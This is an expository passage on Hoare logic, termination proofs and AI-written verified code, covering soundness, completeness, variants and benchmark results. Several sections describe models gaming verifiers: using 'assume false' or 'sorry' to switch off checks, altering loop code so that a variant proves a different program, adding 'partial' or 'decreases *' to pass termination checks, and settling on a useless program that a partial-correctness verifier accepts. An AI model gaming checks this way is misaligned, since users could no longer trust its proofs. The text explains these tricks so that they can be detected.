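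### Tempting rules that are false

Many people would rather reason forwards through a program, and might write the assignment rule like this:

```
{P}  x := e  {P and x = e}
```

It looks reasonable. Whatever was true before is still true, and `x` now equals `e`. For `y := x + 1` with the precondition `x = 0`, it gives `x = 0 and y = x + 1`, which is correct. But for `x := x + 1` with the same precondition, it gives

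```
{x = 0}  x := x + 1  {x = 0 and x = x + 1}
```

No number equals itself plus one, so no state satisfies this postcondition. The triple would be true only if the command never finished, but it finishes with `x` equal to 1. The mistake is that `P` and `e` refer to the old value of `x`, while the `x` on the left of `x = e` refers to the new one. Floyd's forward rule avoids this by giving the old value its own name.

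The false rule also lets us prove false claims about whole programs. In the summation program, for example, it lets us prove the false invariant `s = 0 and i = 0`. The invariant holds after the two opening assignments. The loop body starts with `i := i + 1`, after which the false rule gives `i = i + 1`. This is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything, including whatever the next command needs in order to restore the invariant. We can therefore prove that the loop body preserves the invariant and that the program returns 0 for every `n`, although it actually returns 10 when `n` is 4.

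Hoare's assignment rule is also false when applied to arrays as if each element were an ordinary variable. Apt and Olderog give an example from de Bakker's 1980 work, in which the command is `a[a[2]] := 1` and the postcondition is `a[a[2]] = 1`. Replacing `a[a[2]]` with 1 in the postcondition gives `1 = 1`, so the rule would prove that the postcondition holds after the command from every starting state.

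Suppose `a[1]` and `a[2]` are both 2. Since `a[2]` is 2, the command stores 1 in `a[2]`. Now `a[2]` is 1, so `a[a[2]]` means `a[1]`, which is still 2. The postcondition is false because the command changed `a[2]`, which the postcondition uses as a subscript.

Hoare's solution was to treat the whole array as a single variable. Write `a{i ← v}` for an array that is the same as `a` except that element `i` is `v`. The command `a[i] := v` then becomes the ordinary assignment `a := a{i ← v}`, and the usual substitution is sound again. In the example, let `b` stand for `a{a[2] ← 1}`. The precondition is `b[b[2]] = 1`, and there are two cases:

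- If `a[2] = 2`, then `b[2]` is 1, so the precondition becomes `a[1] = 1`.
- If `a[2] ≠ 2`, then `b[2]` is the same as `a[2]`, and the element at that position is the 1 that the command has just stored. The precondition holds.

The correct precondition is therefore `a[2] ≠ 2 or a[1] = 1`, which rules out the state in which both elements are 2.

Even careful people write unsound rules. Gordon demonstrates this with a loop that counts from `a` to `b`:

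```
            {P} S {P[v := v+1]}
----------------------------------------------
{P[v := a]} for v := a to b do S {P[v := b+1]}
```

A proof rule can look plausible and still be unsound. Take a loop that counts `v` from `a` to `b`. Under one plausible rule, if each pass leads from `P` for the current value of `v` to `P` for the next value, then the whole loop leads from `P` for `a` to `P` for `b + 1`. Now let `P` be `x = v`, let the body be `x := v + 1`, and count from 3 to 1. With this rule we could prove that if `x` is 3 before the loop, it is 2 afterward. But the loop makes no passes, so `x` is still 3. Gordon fixes this case by adding `a ≤ b` to the precondition, but the rule is still unsound. If `P` is `v = 1`, the body is `v := v - 1`, and the loop counts from 1 to 1, we could prove that 2 = 1 when the loop ends. A sound version must also forbid assignments in the body to the counter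 or to any variable in the bounds.

Rules for procedure calls have a worse record. Cook (1978) writes in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* that published versions "often (in fact usually) have technical bugs", and says the same of earlier drafts of that paper. Cook found some of the bugs only when trying to prove the rules sound. Apt and Olderog mention another unsound procedure rule, which its designers had published for the programming language Euclid. A rule therefore needs a soundness proof even when it has a plausible explanation.

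### Can the rules prove everything that is true?

A set of rules that proved nothing at all would be sound, so it is worth asking what Hoare's rules leave out. Apt and Olderog give a tiny example:

```
{true}  x := 0  {x ≠ 1}
```

This is obviously true. The assignment rule gives `{0 ≠ 1} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}`, and the rule of consequence would finish the proof if we knew that `0 ≠ 1`. But none of the six rules is about numbers, so that fact has to come from outside the rules.

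*Completeness of the Hoare rules*, by Winskel, explains why adding a list of axioms for arithmetic cannot give a system that proves every true triple and no false ones. The triple `{true} skip {Q}` is true exactly when `Q` holds in every state, so such a system would also prove every true statement of arithmetic and no false ones. Gödel showed in 1931 that no system with mechanically checkable proofs can do that.

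The halting problem leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a system proved exactly the true triples, and let `S` be a program that sets all its variables itself, so that every run goes the same way. We could run `S` while generating every possible proof, shortest first, and looking for a proof of `{true} S {0 = 1}`. If `S` finishes, we will see it finish. If `S` never finishes, the triple is true and its proof will eventually turn up. Either way we would learn whether `S` halts, but Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every program.

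Cook responded by separating reasoning about programs from reasoning about numbers. Cook proved that every true triple is provable under two assumptions. The first is that the prover may consult an oracle, an imaginary source that supplies every true statement of the assertion language (the language in which preconditions and postconditions are written). The second is that this language is expressive, meaning that for every precondition `P` and program `S`, it contains a formula that describes exactly the final states that `S` can reach from states satisfying `P`. This result is called relative completeness because the proofs may rely on the oracle.

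The difficult part is to show that every loop has a suitable invariant. Apt and Olderog describe a simple argument that Clarke published in 1979. Suppose that `{P} while B do S {Q}` is true, and let `W` describe all the states from which the loop either finishes in a state satisfying `Q` or never finishes. Then `W` is an invariant that proves the triple:

- `P` implies `W`, because the triple is true.
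- If a state satisfies `W` and `B`, the loop makes another pass. The rest of the run still ends in `Q` or never ends, so the state after the pass also satisfies `W`.
- If a state satisfies `W` but not `B`, the loop stops there, so `Q` already holds.

For the summation loop, `W` is `i > n or s = i(i+1)/2`. If `i` is greater than `n`, the loop never ends, so `s` can be anything. `W` is slightly weaker than the invariant in the proof by hand, but it proves the same postcondition.

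Expressiveness is a real restriction, because the final state of a loop depends on its whole history, which may be of any length, while a formula has a fixed number of variables. If the language has both addition and multiplication, a formula can encode the history in two numbers, *a* and *b*, using a trick of Gödel's. The entries of the sequence are the remainders when *a* is divided by 1 + *b*, 1 + 2*b*, 1 + 3*b* and so on. For example, *a* = 1561 and *b* = 6 encode 0, 1, 3, the values that `s` takes at the start of the summation program's loop and after its first two passes, since 1561 leaves those remainders when divided by 7, 13 and 19.

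Cook points out that a program could replace the oracle if statements about whole numbers used only addition and comparison, because there is a method for deciding all such statements. But a language without multiplication cannot describe everything that loops compute. Adding multiplication makes the language expressive, but then no program can replace the oracle, so the proof rules are complete only relative to it.

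In practice, a solver such as Z3 serves as the oracle, and it sometimes returns "unknown". If a model writes a correct program in the small language but cannot prove it correct, the cause is a missing invariant, a missing fact about the data, or a language that cannot express them, not a gap in Hoare's rules.

### Clarke's limit

Programming languages have many features beyond the five commands. Edmund Clarke asked whether every language has rules that are both sound and complete in Cook's sense, and found that some do not. Clarke (1977), in *Programming Language Constructs for Which It Is Impossible to Obtain Good Hoare-Like Axiom Systems*, followed by a journal version in 1979, proved this for any language that combines:

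- procedures that take other procedures as parameters;
- recursion, which lets a procedure call itself;
- static scope, under which a name refers to the variable visible where the programmer wrote the procedure, even if the call comes from elsewhere;
- global variables;
- procedures declared inside other procedures.

Algol 60 and Pascal both have all five.

The proof avoids arithmetic by restricting every variable to 0 or 1. A tool can then decide any assertion by trying all the values, and every assertion language for such variables is expressive, so both of Cook's assumptions hold without an oracle. Halting also becomes decidable for programs without procedures, since ten variables, for example, have only 1,024 possible states, and a program that reaches the same point twice in the same state will loop forever.

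With the five features together, though, a program has unlimited memory even if each variable holds a single bit. Clarke showed how to store a queue in a chain of unfinished procedure calls. Each call keeps one entry in a local variable and passes down a procedure that later calls can use to access it. A machine with such a queue can compute anything that a Turing machine can, so no method can decide whether these programs halt. A sound and relatively complete set of rules would provide such a method, by the same search for a proof of `{true} S {0 = 1}`, so no such set exists.

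Clarke also stated that removing any one of the five features makes good rules possible again, but this took longer to establish. As Apt and Olderog recount, Langmaack and Olderog found in 1980 that the argument for languages without global variables was wrong. German, Clarke and Halpern proved the claim for that case in 1989, in a paper of more than 90 pages.

Sound rules remain sound in a rich language, so proofs in it are no less reliable. However, some correct programs in such a language cannot be proved correct with rules of this kind.

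### When a model writes the proof

By the soundness theorem, a triple is true if every line of its proof follows from the rules and the facts that the proof takes for granted are true. The theorem applies whether the proof's author is a logician, a language model or a program that generates symbols at random.

This matters because checking a proof is much easier than writing one. As Gordon notes, a program can decide whether a formal proof is valid by going through it line by line. Suppose that only one in a hundred of a model's proofs is valid. Users would have little reason to believe the model when it says that some code is correct. But a sound checker rejects the 99 invalid proofs, and the one that passes is as trustworthy as a valid proof written by an expert. A model that is trying to deceive its users can choose which true triples to prove, but it cannot construct a valid proof of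 a false one. Code review doesn't offer this protection, because a skilled author can write incorrect code that looks right to a reviewer. With a proof, users need to trust the checker rather than the author, and people can examine the checker once and use it for every proof.

A proof can be trusted only if the facts it assumes are true. Apt and Olderog's statement of the soundness theorem requires this of every assertion that the rule of consequence uses without proof. In Hoare's division proof, those assertions are the two lines of arithmetic. If even one assertion is false, the theorem no longer guarantees that the proof's conclusion is true.

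To see why, suppose a model adds the assumption `0 = 1`. This formula contains no variables, so substitution doesn't change it, and every assignment preserves it. It is also an invariant of every loop. The rules therefore prove `{0 = 1} S {0 = 1}` for every program `S` in the small language. Under the assumption, any precondition `P` implies `0 = 1`, and `0 = 1` implies any postcondition `Q`. By the rule of consequence, `{P} S {Q}` is provable for every `P`, `S` and `Q`.

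A reviewer would probably spot `0 = 1`, but other false assumptions can be much harder to notice. For example, the claim that `-i` is positive for every negative `i` is true of the unbounded integers but, as in the absolute-value example, false for Java's −2147483648. Anyone who assumes the claim along with the correct rules of 32-bit arithmetic can derive that −2147483648 is positive. Since it is also negative, this is a contradiction, which again makes every triple provable, including triples about programs that never negate anything. People who accept a proof from a model can therefore skip its steps, but they have to check its assumptions. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on.

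## What does a proof say about a program that never stops?

A partial-correctness proof covers only the runs that finish. If a program has no such runs, the proof guarantees nothing, and it is also very easy to find. Take `while true do skip`, which does nothing, for ever. For any precondition `P` and any postcondition `Q`, three lines are enough:

```
{true and true} skip {true}                     (skip, consequence)
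{true} while true do skip {true and not true}   (while)
{P} while true do skip {Q}                      (consequence)
```

The invariant and the loop condition are both `true`, so the loop's postcondition is the contradiction `true and not true`. A contradiction implies anything, so the rule of consequence allows any `Q`. The endless loop therefore meets the specification of the summation program, where `Q` is `s = n(n+1)/2`, and that of a sorting routine, where `Q` is "the list is in alphabetical order". Logicians call such claims vacuously true because they are about the program's final states, and it has none. The rules are still sound, since all these triples are true.

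Some verifiers, such as Gobra for the language Go, check termination only on request. After a call to a function that never returns, a Gobra user can assert anything about the result `r`, such as `r == 1`. Gobra's tutorial describes this as harmless because the program never reaches the assertion.

### Wrong programs with valid proofs

Nobody would mistake `while true do skip` for a sorting routine, but the same gap can hide in ordinary code. The summation program runs for ever on negative inputs, which its precondition `true` admits. The formula `n(n+1)/2` gives 3 for `n = -3`, but the program never returns an answer. (With Java's 32-bit arithmetic, `i` would wrap around and reach −3 after 4,294,967,293 passes, with −2147483645 in `s`.)

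Now suppose that the programmer forgets the line `i := i + 1`:

```
s := 0; i := 0;
while i ≠ n do s := s + i
```

This program is useless. It stops only if `n` is 0, and for every other `n` it adds 0 to 0 for ever. Yet it meets the same specification, with the invariant `i = 0 and s = 0`:

```
entry:  true implies 0 = 0 and 0 = 0
body:   i = 0 and s = 0 and i ≠ n  implies  i = 0 and s + i = 0
exit:   i = 0 and s = 0 and i = n  implies  s = n(n+1)/2
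```

The exit condition holds because `n` has to be 0 when the loop exits, and the sum is then 0 too. Swapping the two commands in the loop body makes the proof fail, but deleting one does not. A test with `n = 4` would reveal the bug, because the program would hang. A model that revises its code until a verifier accepts it could stop at this version if the verifier checked only partial correctness.

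### A quantity that cannot fall for ever

To rule out such programs, the prover needs a second kind of evidence, the decreasing quantity that Turing asked programmers for in 1949. Its modern name is a variant. Textbooks often write total-correctness triples with square brackets, so `[P] S [Q]` means that every run of `S` from a state satisfying `P` finishes, and finishes in a state satisfying `Q`. The rule for loops becomes:

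```
I and B implies v ≥ 0      [I and B and v = k] S [I and v < k]
--------------------------------------------------------------
               [I] while B do S [I and not B]
```

The variant `v` is an expression whose value is always an integer. The name `k` does not appear in the program and only records the value of `v` before the pass. The rule now also requires that `v` be at least zero before each pass and that every pass lower it.

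The soundness proof is by contradiction. Suppose that both premises are true and that some run of the loop starts in a state satisfying `I` but never finishes. Each pass finishes, because the premise about `S` is a total-correctness triple, so the run must make infinitely many passes. Each pass starts in a state satisfying `I and B`, since every pass preserves `I` and the loop would have stopped if `B` were false. Let *v*₀, *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on be the values of the variant at the start of each pass. They are non-negative whole numbers, and each is smaller than the one before. Such a sequence has at most *v*₀ + 1 members, which contradicts there being infinitely many passes. So every run that starts in a state satisfying `I` finishes, and the soundness proof for partial correctness shows that its final state satisfies `I and not B`.

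This argument would fail for fractions, because 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on decrease for ever without going below zero. The argument requires a well-founded ordering, meaning one with no infinite descending sequence. The course notes from Instituto Superior Técnico state the rule for any such ordering.

For the summation program, the precondition becomes `n ≥ 0`, the invariant becomes `s = i(i+1)/2 and i ≤ n`, and the variant is `n - i`. The old proof still takes care of `s`, which leaves four things to check:

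- At the start `i` is 0, so `i ≤ n` follows from the precondition.
- If `i ≤ n` and `i ≠ n`, then `i < n`, so `i + 1 ≤ n` and the pass preserves the new part of the invariant.
- If `i ≤ n`, then `n - i ≥ 0`.
- A pass changes `n - i` into `n - (i + 1)`, which is smaller by 1.

With `n = 4`, the variant takes the values 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

Both faulty versions now fail. With the precondition `true`, `n` can be −3, and the invariant `i ≤ n` then fails at the start because `i` is 0. Dropping `i ≤ n` from the invariant doesn't help, because nothing then guarantees that the variant `n - i` is non-negative. For `n = -3` it takes the values −3, −4, −5 and so on, so it falls on every pass but does not prove that the loop stops. In the version without `i := i + 1`, the variant stays the same on a pass where it has to fall. No other variant would work, because for `n = 4` a pass leaves every variable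 unchanged, and therefore the value of any expression too.

Total correctness guarantees that a run finishes, but not that it finishes soon. A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ has an obvious variant, but it would run for centuries.

### When one number is not enough

Some loops end even though no simple quantity falls on every pass. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example ("ranking function" is another name for a variant):

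```
while x > 0 do (x := x - y; y := y + 1)
```

If `y` starts below zero, subtracting it makes `x` grow. But `y` goes up by 1 on every pass, and once it is positive, `x` shrinks until the loop stops.

No linear variant `ax + by + c`, with constants *a*, *b* and *c*, can prove this for all starting values. Each pass lowers the expression by `ay - b`. If *a* is not zero, this amount is negative for some values of `y`, and the expression rises. If *a* is zero, the amount is −*b*, so *b* must be negative. But then `by + c` drops below zero when `y` is large enough, and `x` may still be positive.

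A pair of numbers works. Let the first be `1 - y` as long as `y ≤ 0`, and 0 after that. Let the second be `x`. Compare pairs in the way a dictionary orders words, so that the second number matters only if the first is the same. This is called lexicographic order. A run that starts with `x = 2` and `y = -2` looks like this:

| Passes completed | `x` | `y` | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | (3, 2) |
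| 1 | 4 | −1 | (2, 4) |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | (1, 5) |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | (0, 5) |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | (0, 4) |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | (0, 2) |
| 6 | −1 | 4 | loop stops |

Every pair is smaller than the one above it, although `x` itself rises at first. The pairs cannot keep getting smaller forever, because the first number can fall only finitely many times, and after its last fall the second would have to fall on every pass, which it can also do only finitely many times. The starting pair does not limit the number of passes, as a single whole number would, because the second number can rise to any value whenever the first one falls.

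Functions that call themselves can need the same ordering. The standard example is the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers. Verus' *Lexicographic decreases clauses* explains that each inner call either lowers the first argument, in which case the second can take any value, or keeps the first and lowers the second.

### Why no tool can settle every case

Every deterministic loop that always ends has a variant, namely the number of passes remaining. Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can find a variant whenever one exists and report an endless loop whenever none does.

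Suppose somebody had written a procedure `halts(p, x)` that always answers, correctly, whether program `p` stops on input `x`. Then anybody could write a program `D` that takes the text of another program as its input:

```
D(p):  if halts(p, p) then (while true do skip) else skip
```

When `D` runs on its own text, it enters the endless loop if `halts(D, D)` returns yes and stops at once if it returns no. Either answer is wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

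The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but we can still prove things about many particular ones. The summation program, for example, needed four short checks. But any tool will return "unknown" or run out of time on some programs.

It is also possible to prove that a program never stops. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) describes the usual kind of proof, a recurrent set, which is a non-empty set of states from each of which the program can move to another state in the set. In the original summation program, the states with `n < 0` and `i ≥ 0` form a recurrent set. In each of them `i ≠ n`, so the loop makes another pass, and `i` is still non-negative afterwards. The opening assignments put every run with a negative `n` into this set, so those runs never stop.

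Every program with an infinite run has a recurrent set, just as every deterministic loop that ends has a variant. This is consistent with Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide halting for every program, because a tool that searched for both would also have to prove that what it had found was a variant or a recurrent set. Whatever axioms it uses, there will be loops for which it can prove neither.

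Many infinite loops in real software are much easier to catch. *Non-Termination Proving* (2025) describes Pulse∞, a conventional analysis tool for very large code bases that follows each loop only to a fixed depth. It found 15 bugs with a depth of 20, and 14 of those with a depth of 3.

### The Collatz loop

A loop doesn't have to be complicated to defeat everybody. This one comes from Dafny's *Termination*, a tutorial:

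```
while 1 < n {
  n := if n % 2 == 0 then n / 2 else n * 3 + 1;
}
```

The Collatz loop halves `n` if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when `n` reaches 1. From 6, `n` goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. From 27, it takes 111 passes to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops for every positive `n`. Nobody has found a variant that proves it. The value of `n` doesn't work because a variant must decrease on every pass, and `n` sometimes rises, as it does from 3 to 10.

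A beginner could prove the partial-correctness triple with precondition `n ≥ 1` and postcondition `n = 1`. The invariant `n ≥ 1` is enough, because each pass preserves it and on exit `n` is also at most 1, so `n = 1`. Proving the total-correctness triple for the same program and conditions is a famous open problem.

AI-assisted mathematics has so far produced only partial results on the Collatz conjecture. ProofAtlas, a site for formal mathematics produced with AI agents, lists a September 2026 result by Lech Mazur, with a proof checked in Lean. It shows that at least a fixed positive fraction of starting values below any large enough bound reach 1 within 10.46 ln(*n*) steps. This leaves open what the remaining starting values do. Two months earlier, Ramana Kumar had published what looked like a complete Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. According to *Postmortem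 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

### What verifiers require

Dafny checks total correctness unless the user opts out. Programmers often don't have to write a variant, because Dafny tries `B - A` for a loop with the test `A < B`. Dafny is also slightly more lenient than the rule above suggests. For example, if `i` starts at 0 and a loop adds 5 to it while `i < 11`, the variant `11 - i` goes through 11, 6, 1 and −4. Dafny accepts this variant because the loop ends once it is negative.

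A programmer can opt out of the termination check by writing `decreases *`. This suits programs whose termination nobody can prove, such as the Collatz loop, and programs that should run indefinitely, such as a server or some agents. According to Dafny's reference manual, a method that contains a loop or calls a method marked this way must have `decreases *` in its own header. A reader can therefore tell from the header whether the postcondition comes with a guarantee that the method returns. This is worth checking in code from a model, because the summation method that never increases `i` would pass verification if it had `decreases *` on both the loop and the method and used the invariant `i = 0 and s = 0`.

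Verus, the verifier for Rust, gives a weaker guarantee for executable code. By default, it requires a `decreases` clause on every loop and every recursive function. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* warns that this check shows only that a function terminates if all the functions it calls terminate, and that users should treat it as a "lint", meaning an automatic warning about likely mistakes. Users can turn the check off for a function, a module or a whole package with one attribute. A postcondition in Verus therefore states what is true if the function returns.

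Lean functions usually repeat work through recursion, that is, by calling themselves. In the simplest case, structural recursion, every inner call receives a smaller piece of the original argument, such as the rest of a list after its first element. Lean detects this pattern automatically. For other kinds of recursion, it tries to find a variant or uses one supplied by the programmer. For example, when a function searches upwards from `start` to `to`, its arguments don't get smaller, but `to - start` decreases with each call.

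A programmer who has no termination proof for a Lean function can mark it `partial`. The function still compiles and runs, but its behavior is completely opaque to the prover, as Lean's developers explain in a blog post on recursive definitions. Proofs can use little more than the fact that it exists and the type of its result. A model that adds `partial` to get past the termination checker will get working code, but it can no longer prove from the definition that the result is right. *Recursive Definitions*, a chapter of the Lean manual, describes a compromise for some types of function, including those that may return "no result". Marking such a function `partial_fixpoint` gives the prover its defining equation and a theorem for proving partial correctness.

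### When the function is part of the logic

Verus lets executable code run for ever but insists that functions in specifications terminate, and Dafny likewise forbids `decreases *` on functions and lemmas. The reason is that an endless function in the logic can make the whole system inconsistent. Verus' *Recursive functions, decreases, fuel* has a one-line example:

```
spec fn bogus(i: int) -> int { bogus(i) + 1 }
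```

As a program, this would call itself until the computer ran out of memory. As a definition in logic, it is the equation `bogus(i) = bogus(i) + 1`, which is supposed to hold for every `i`. Subtracting `bogus(3)` from both sides of the equation for `i = 3` gives `0 = 1`. Every triple can be proved from `0 = 1`, so Verus rejects the definition.

An endless method is harmless by comparison, because any false conclusion that a proof draws from a call to it applies only after the call returns, which never happens. An equation in the logic doesn't depend on anything running, so the proof can use it everywhere, including in code that does finish.

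Some definitions that never terminate are consistent. The equation `f(x) = f(x)` is true of every function, and `f(x) = f(x + 1)` is true of every constant function. But a proof of termination guarantees that exactly one function satisfies the equation, so the equation is safe to assume.

A verifier must also check that recursive lemmas terminate, because otherwise it could accept a proof of a false statement. Suppose a lemma concludes `0 = 1` and its proof is just a call to itself. If the verifier assumed the contract of the inner call, as it does for recursive procedures, it would accept this circular proof. The assumption is safe for procedures only because it concerns runs that finish. Lemmas are never run, so the verifier has to establish in advance that the chain of calls would end.

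### Can language models tell whether a program stops?

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a program terminates. It used all 2,328 C programs in the termination category of SV-COMP 2025, an annual competition for verification tools. About two-thirds of the programs stop on every input. A model could answer "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown".

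In the competition, a correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, so the answer is worth giving only if the chance of being right is above about 94%. A correct "does not terminate" earns 1 point if it comes with a witness, and a wrong one loses 16. The witness is a graph of program states that contains the endless cycle, and the verifier UAutomizer checks it.

Sultan and colleagues counted a model's answer only if ten attempts agreed on it, and otherwise recorded "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Among the competition's tools, only the winner, PROTON, scored higher. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, scored 546.

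These scores measure good judgment more than proof. UAutomizer accepted a witness for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers, and the models did not have to supply any evidence for "terminates". All five models also did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a user who has only a model's answer still cannot tell whether it is correct.

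The graph format may cause part of the difficulty. In a smaller experiment, Sultan and colleagues instead asked models for a formula that describes exactly the inputs on which a program runs for ever. For the original summation program, the right answer is `n < 0`. In Dijkstra's terms, the formula is the negation of `wp(S, true)`. Annotators worked out the formulas for 40 short programs, and the solver Z3 checked whether each model's formula was equivalent to the annotators' formula. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on the first attempt 87% of the time, compared with 80% for graphs on the same programs. On another 40 programs involving products and squares, its formulas were right 76.7% of the time. Some of its wrong formulas covered only part of the inputs on which the program runs for ever.

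Li and colleagues instead rely on a verifier to judge the model's answer. Their tool, RAINFALL, prompts a model for a variant and has UAutomizer check it. RAINFALL marks four places in and around the loop where the model adds variables and assertions. The variables record the variant before and after each pass. The assertions state that the variant is non-negative, that it decreases, and that the loop stops once it is negative. If a check fails, RAINFALL sends the reason back to the model, which tries again, with at most six queries per program.

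In the loop with `x := x - y`, a model might change that line to `x := x - 1` and offer `x` as the variant. The proof would be valid, but for a different program, so RAINFALL compares the code with the original. A proof that succeeds for the original loop uses two phases, in which `-y` falls until it is negative and `x` falls from then on. If the model leaves out the assertion that `x` falls, the remaining assertions could all be true of a loop that never ends, so RAINFALL also checks that none is missing. If the model writes `x - 2` in place of `x`, UAutomizer finds a counterexample at `x = 1` and `y = 1`, where `-y` and `x - 2` are both already −1 but the loop has another pass to make.

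In experiments on a set of 170 programs, the checks caught all three kinds of error, with 3 cases of altered code, 16 of missing or incomplete annotations and 5 in which the assertions failed verification. These errors required another query to the model but did not lead to a false claim of termination.

With the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs (93%), including 302 on the first query. PROTON proved 311, and at least one of the two tools proved 346. On the set of 170, RAINFALL performed about equally well with three models. It proved 163 with GPT-5.5 at about 9 cents per program, 161 with DeepSeek at 1.5 cents, and 160 with Claude Opus 4.7 at 29 cents. With Qwen-Plus, it proved only 138.

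These were fairly easy conditions. Every program had a single loop and was known to terminate, the two sets that make up the 358 shared some programs, and the models' training data may have included the public benchmarks. The proofs also don't account for integer overflow, the same limitation as in the proof of the absolute-value function over unbounded integers.

In three of DeepSeek's nine failures on the set of 170, the model had found a valid variant, but UAutomizer verified it only when given ten minutes instead of one. GPT-5.5 solved three of the others within the normal limit, and PROTON proved the last three.

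## How well do AI models write code together with its proof?

RAINFALL uses a model to generate one missing part of a proof, the variant. Given a specification, a model can also write everything else: the code, the loop invariants, the lemmas and the termination argument. The success rate depends on the model, the language, the number of retries allowed and what the model can look up between tries.

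### Generate, verify, repair

Most systems for this task run some version of the same loop. *A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, uses a simple one:

1. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with blanks where the code and the proof should go.
2. It returns text for each blank.
3. A script inserts the text into the original file and searches it for tricks that switch off the proof checker.
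4. The verifier runs on the complete file.
5. If the script and the verifier both accept the file, the model has solved the task. Otherwise the failed file and the error messages go into the next prompt.
6. After five failed attempts (ten on one difficult set), the task counts as unsolved.

The best-known tricks are `assume false` in Dafny, which makes the verifier assume a contradiction, and `sorry` in Lean, which stands in for a missing proof. The benchmark's designers also worried that a model might open a comment in one blank and close it in another, commenting out the specification in between, but no model did this.

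Tan records a repair that a model made during training. The task was to find the largest of the first `n` elements of an array `a`. The postcondition, `is_max(max, a, n)`, requires that `max` be one of those elements and that none of them exceed it. The model's first attempt had two invariants. The first was the postcondition with `n` replaced by `i`, the number of elements examined so far. The second was that `max == a[0]` and no element examined so far is larger than `max`.

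Dafny could not prove the postcondition from them. The clause `max == a[0]` is also wrong for any array whose first element isn't the largest. After two more failed attempts, the model found invariants that verified. They drop the false clause and give the solver the two halves of `is_max` as separate facts: `max` is one of the first `i` elements, and it is an upper bound on them. They also state that `i` is at least 1 and never exceeds `n`, a bound that Tan's version of the summation program needed too.

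### From 27% to 95% in Lean

The vericoding benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They come from older verification benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. Nine models tried the tasks that passed quality checks. Together they solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The Lean figure excludes about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The best individual results were 67.5% in Dafny, by Claude Opus 4.1, and 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, both by GPT-5.

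In some of these successes, the proof is valid but the specification doesn't match the intended task. The designers read a sample of the solutions and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations.

The Lean score is also badly out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reran 423 of the Lean tasks, choosing the three sets with the best specifications. One of them is VERINA, in which the company Harmonic has since reported errors in about 10% of the specifications. Under the original procedure and with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved only 24.6%, hardly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025. Yao then let the model reason before it answered, keep the whole conversation instead of starting afresh each round, and search Lean's mathematical library for useful lemmas. With these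 changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty.

Over ten calls, GPT-5.4 submitted an average of about 3.5 proof attempts per unsolved task, fewer than the five that the old procedure allowed, and ran about 17.5 searches. The jump to 60.3% therefore did not come from more attempts, but Yao introduced the three changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

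The extra calls helped most on the hardest set, 62 tasks about arithmetic on very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 12 of them after ten calls, 20 after twenty, 42 after thirty and 54 after fifty. Yao suspects that the model sticks with its first strategy for many rounds before it tries a better one. Weaker models gain much less from extra calls. After fifty calls, GPT-5.4-mini had solved 57.0% of the 423 tasks and Gemini 3 Flash 38.1%.

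### The same contract in three languages

The 2025 scores come from different tasks in each of the three languages, so they don't show that Lean is three times as hard as Dafny. Zhao and colleagues designed ALGOVERI to remove this difference. For each of 77 textbook algorithms and data structures, such as red-black trees and maximum flow, experts wrote specifications with the same preconditions and postconditions in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

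A specification of sorting doesn't distinguish merge sort from bubble sort, so a language model also judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. In the table, the first number is how many of the 77 programs the verifier accepted, and the second is how many of those the judge also accepted.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
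| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 38 → 33 | 11 → 9 | 18 → 9 |

The judge rejected programs that bypassed the proof with `assume` or `sorry`. It also rejected programs that implemented a simpler algorithm than the task described, although such programs can be correct and merely slow.

Dafny keeps its lead even with identical contracts, and Gemini 3 Flash's errors suggest why. In Dafny, the model fixed its syntax and type errors within a few rounds and spent the rest on invariants and assertions, while the solver handled the routine steps. Its success rate nearly tripled over the 15 rounds. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end because a program must satisfy both Rust's strict rules and Verus's own. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas, and it also misapplied real ones. That fits Yao's results, since a library search lets the model find out which lemmas exist.

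Verus proofs also have to rule out integer overflow, because executable Verus code uses Rust's fixed-width integers, while Dafny's integers are unbounded. For example, a Verus proof about a 32-bit absolute-value function has to account for −2147483648, whose absolute value is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. Part of the gap between models' results in the two languages therefore reflects a difference in what the proofs guarantee.

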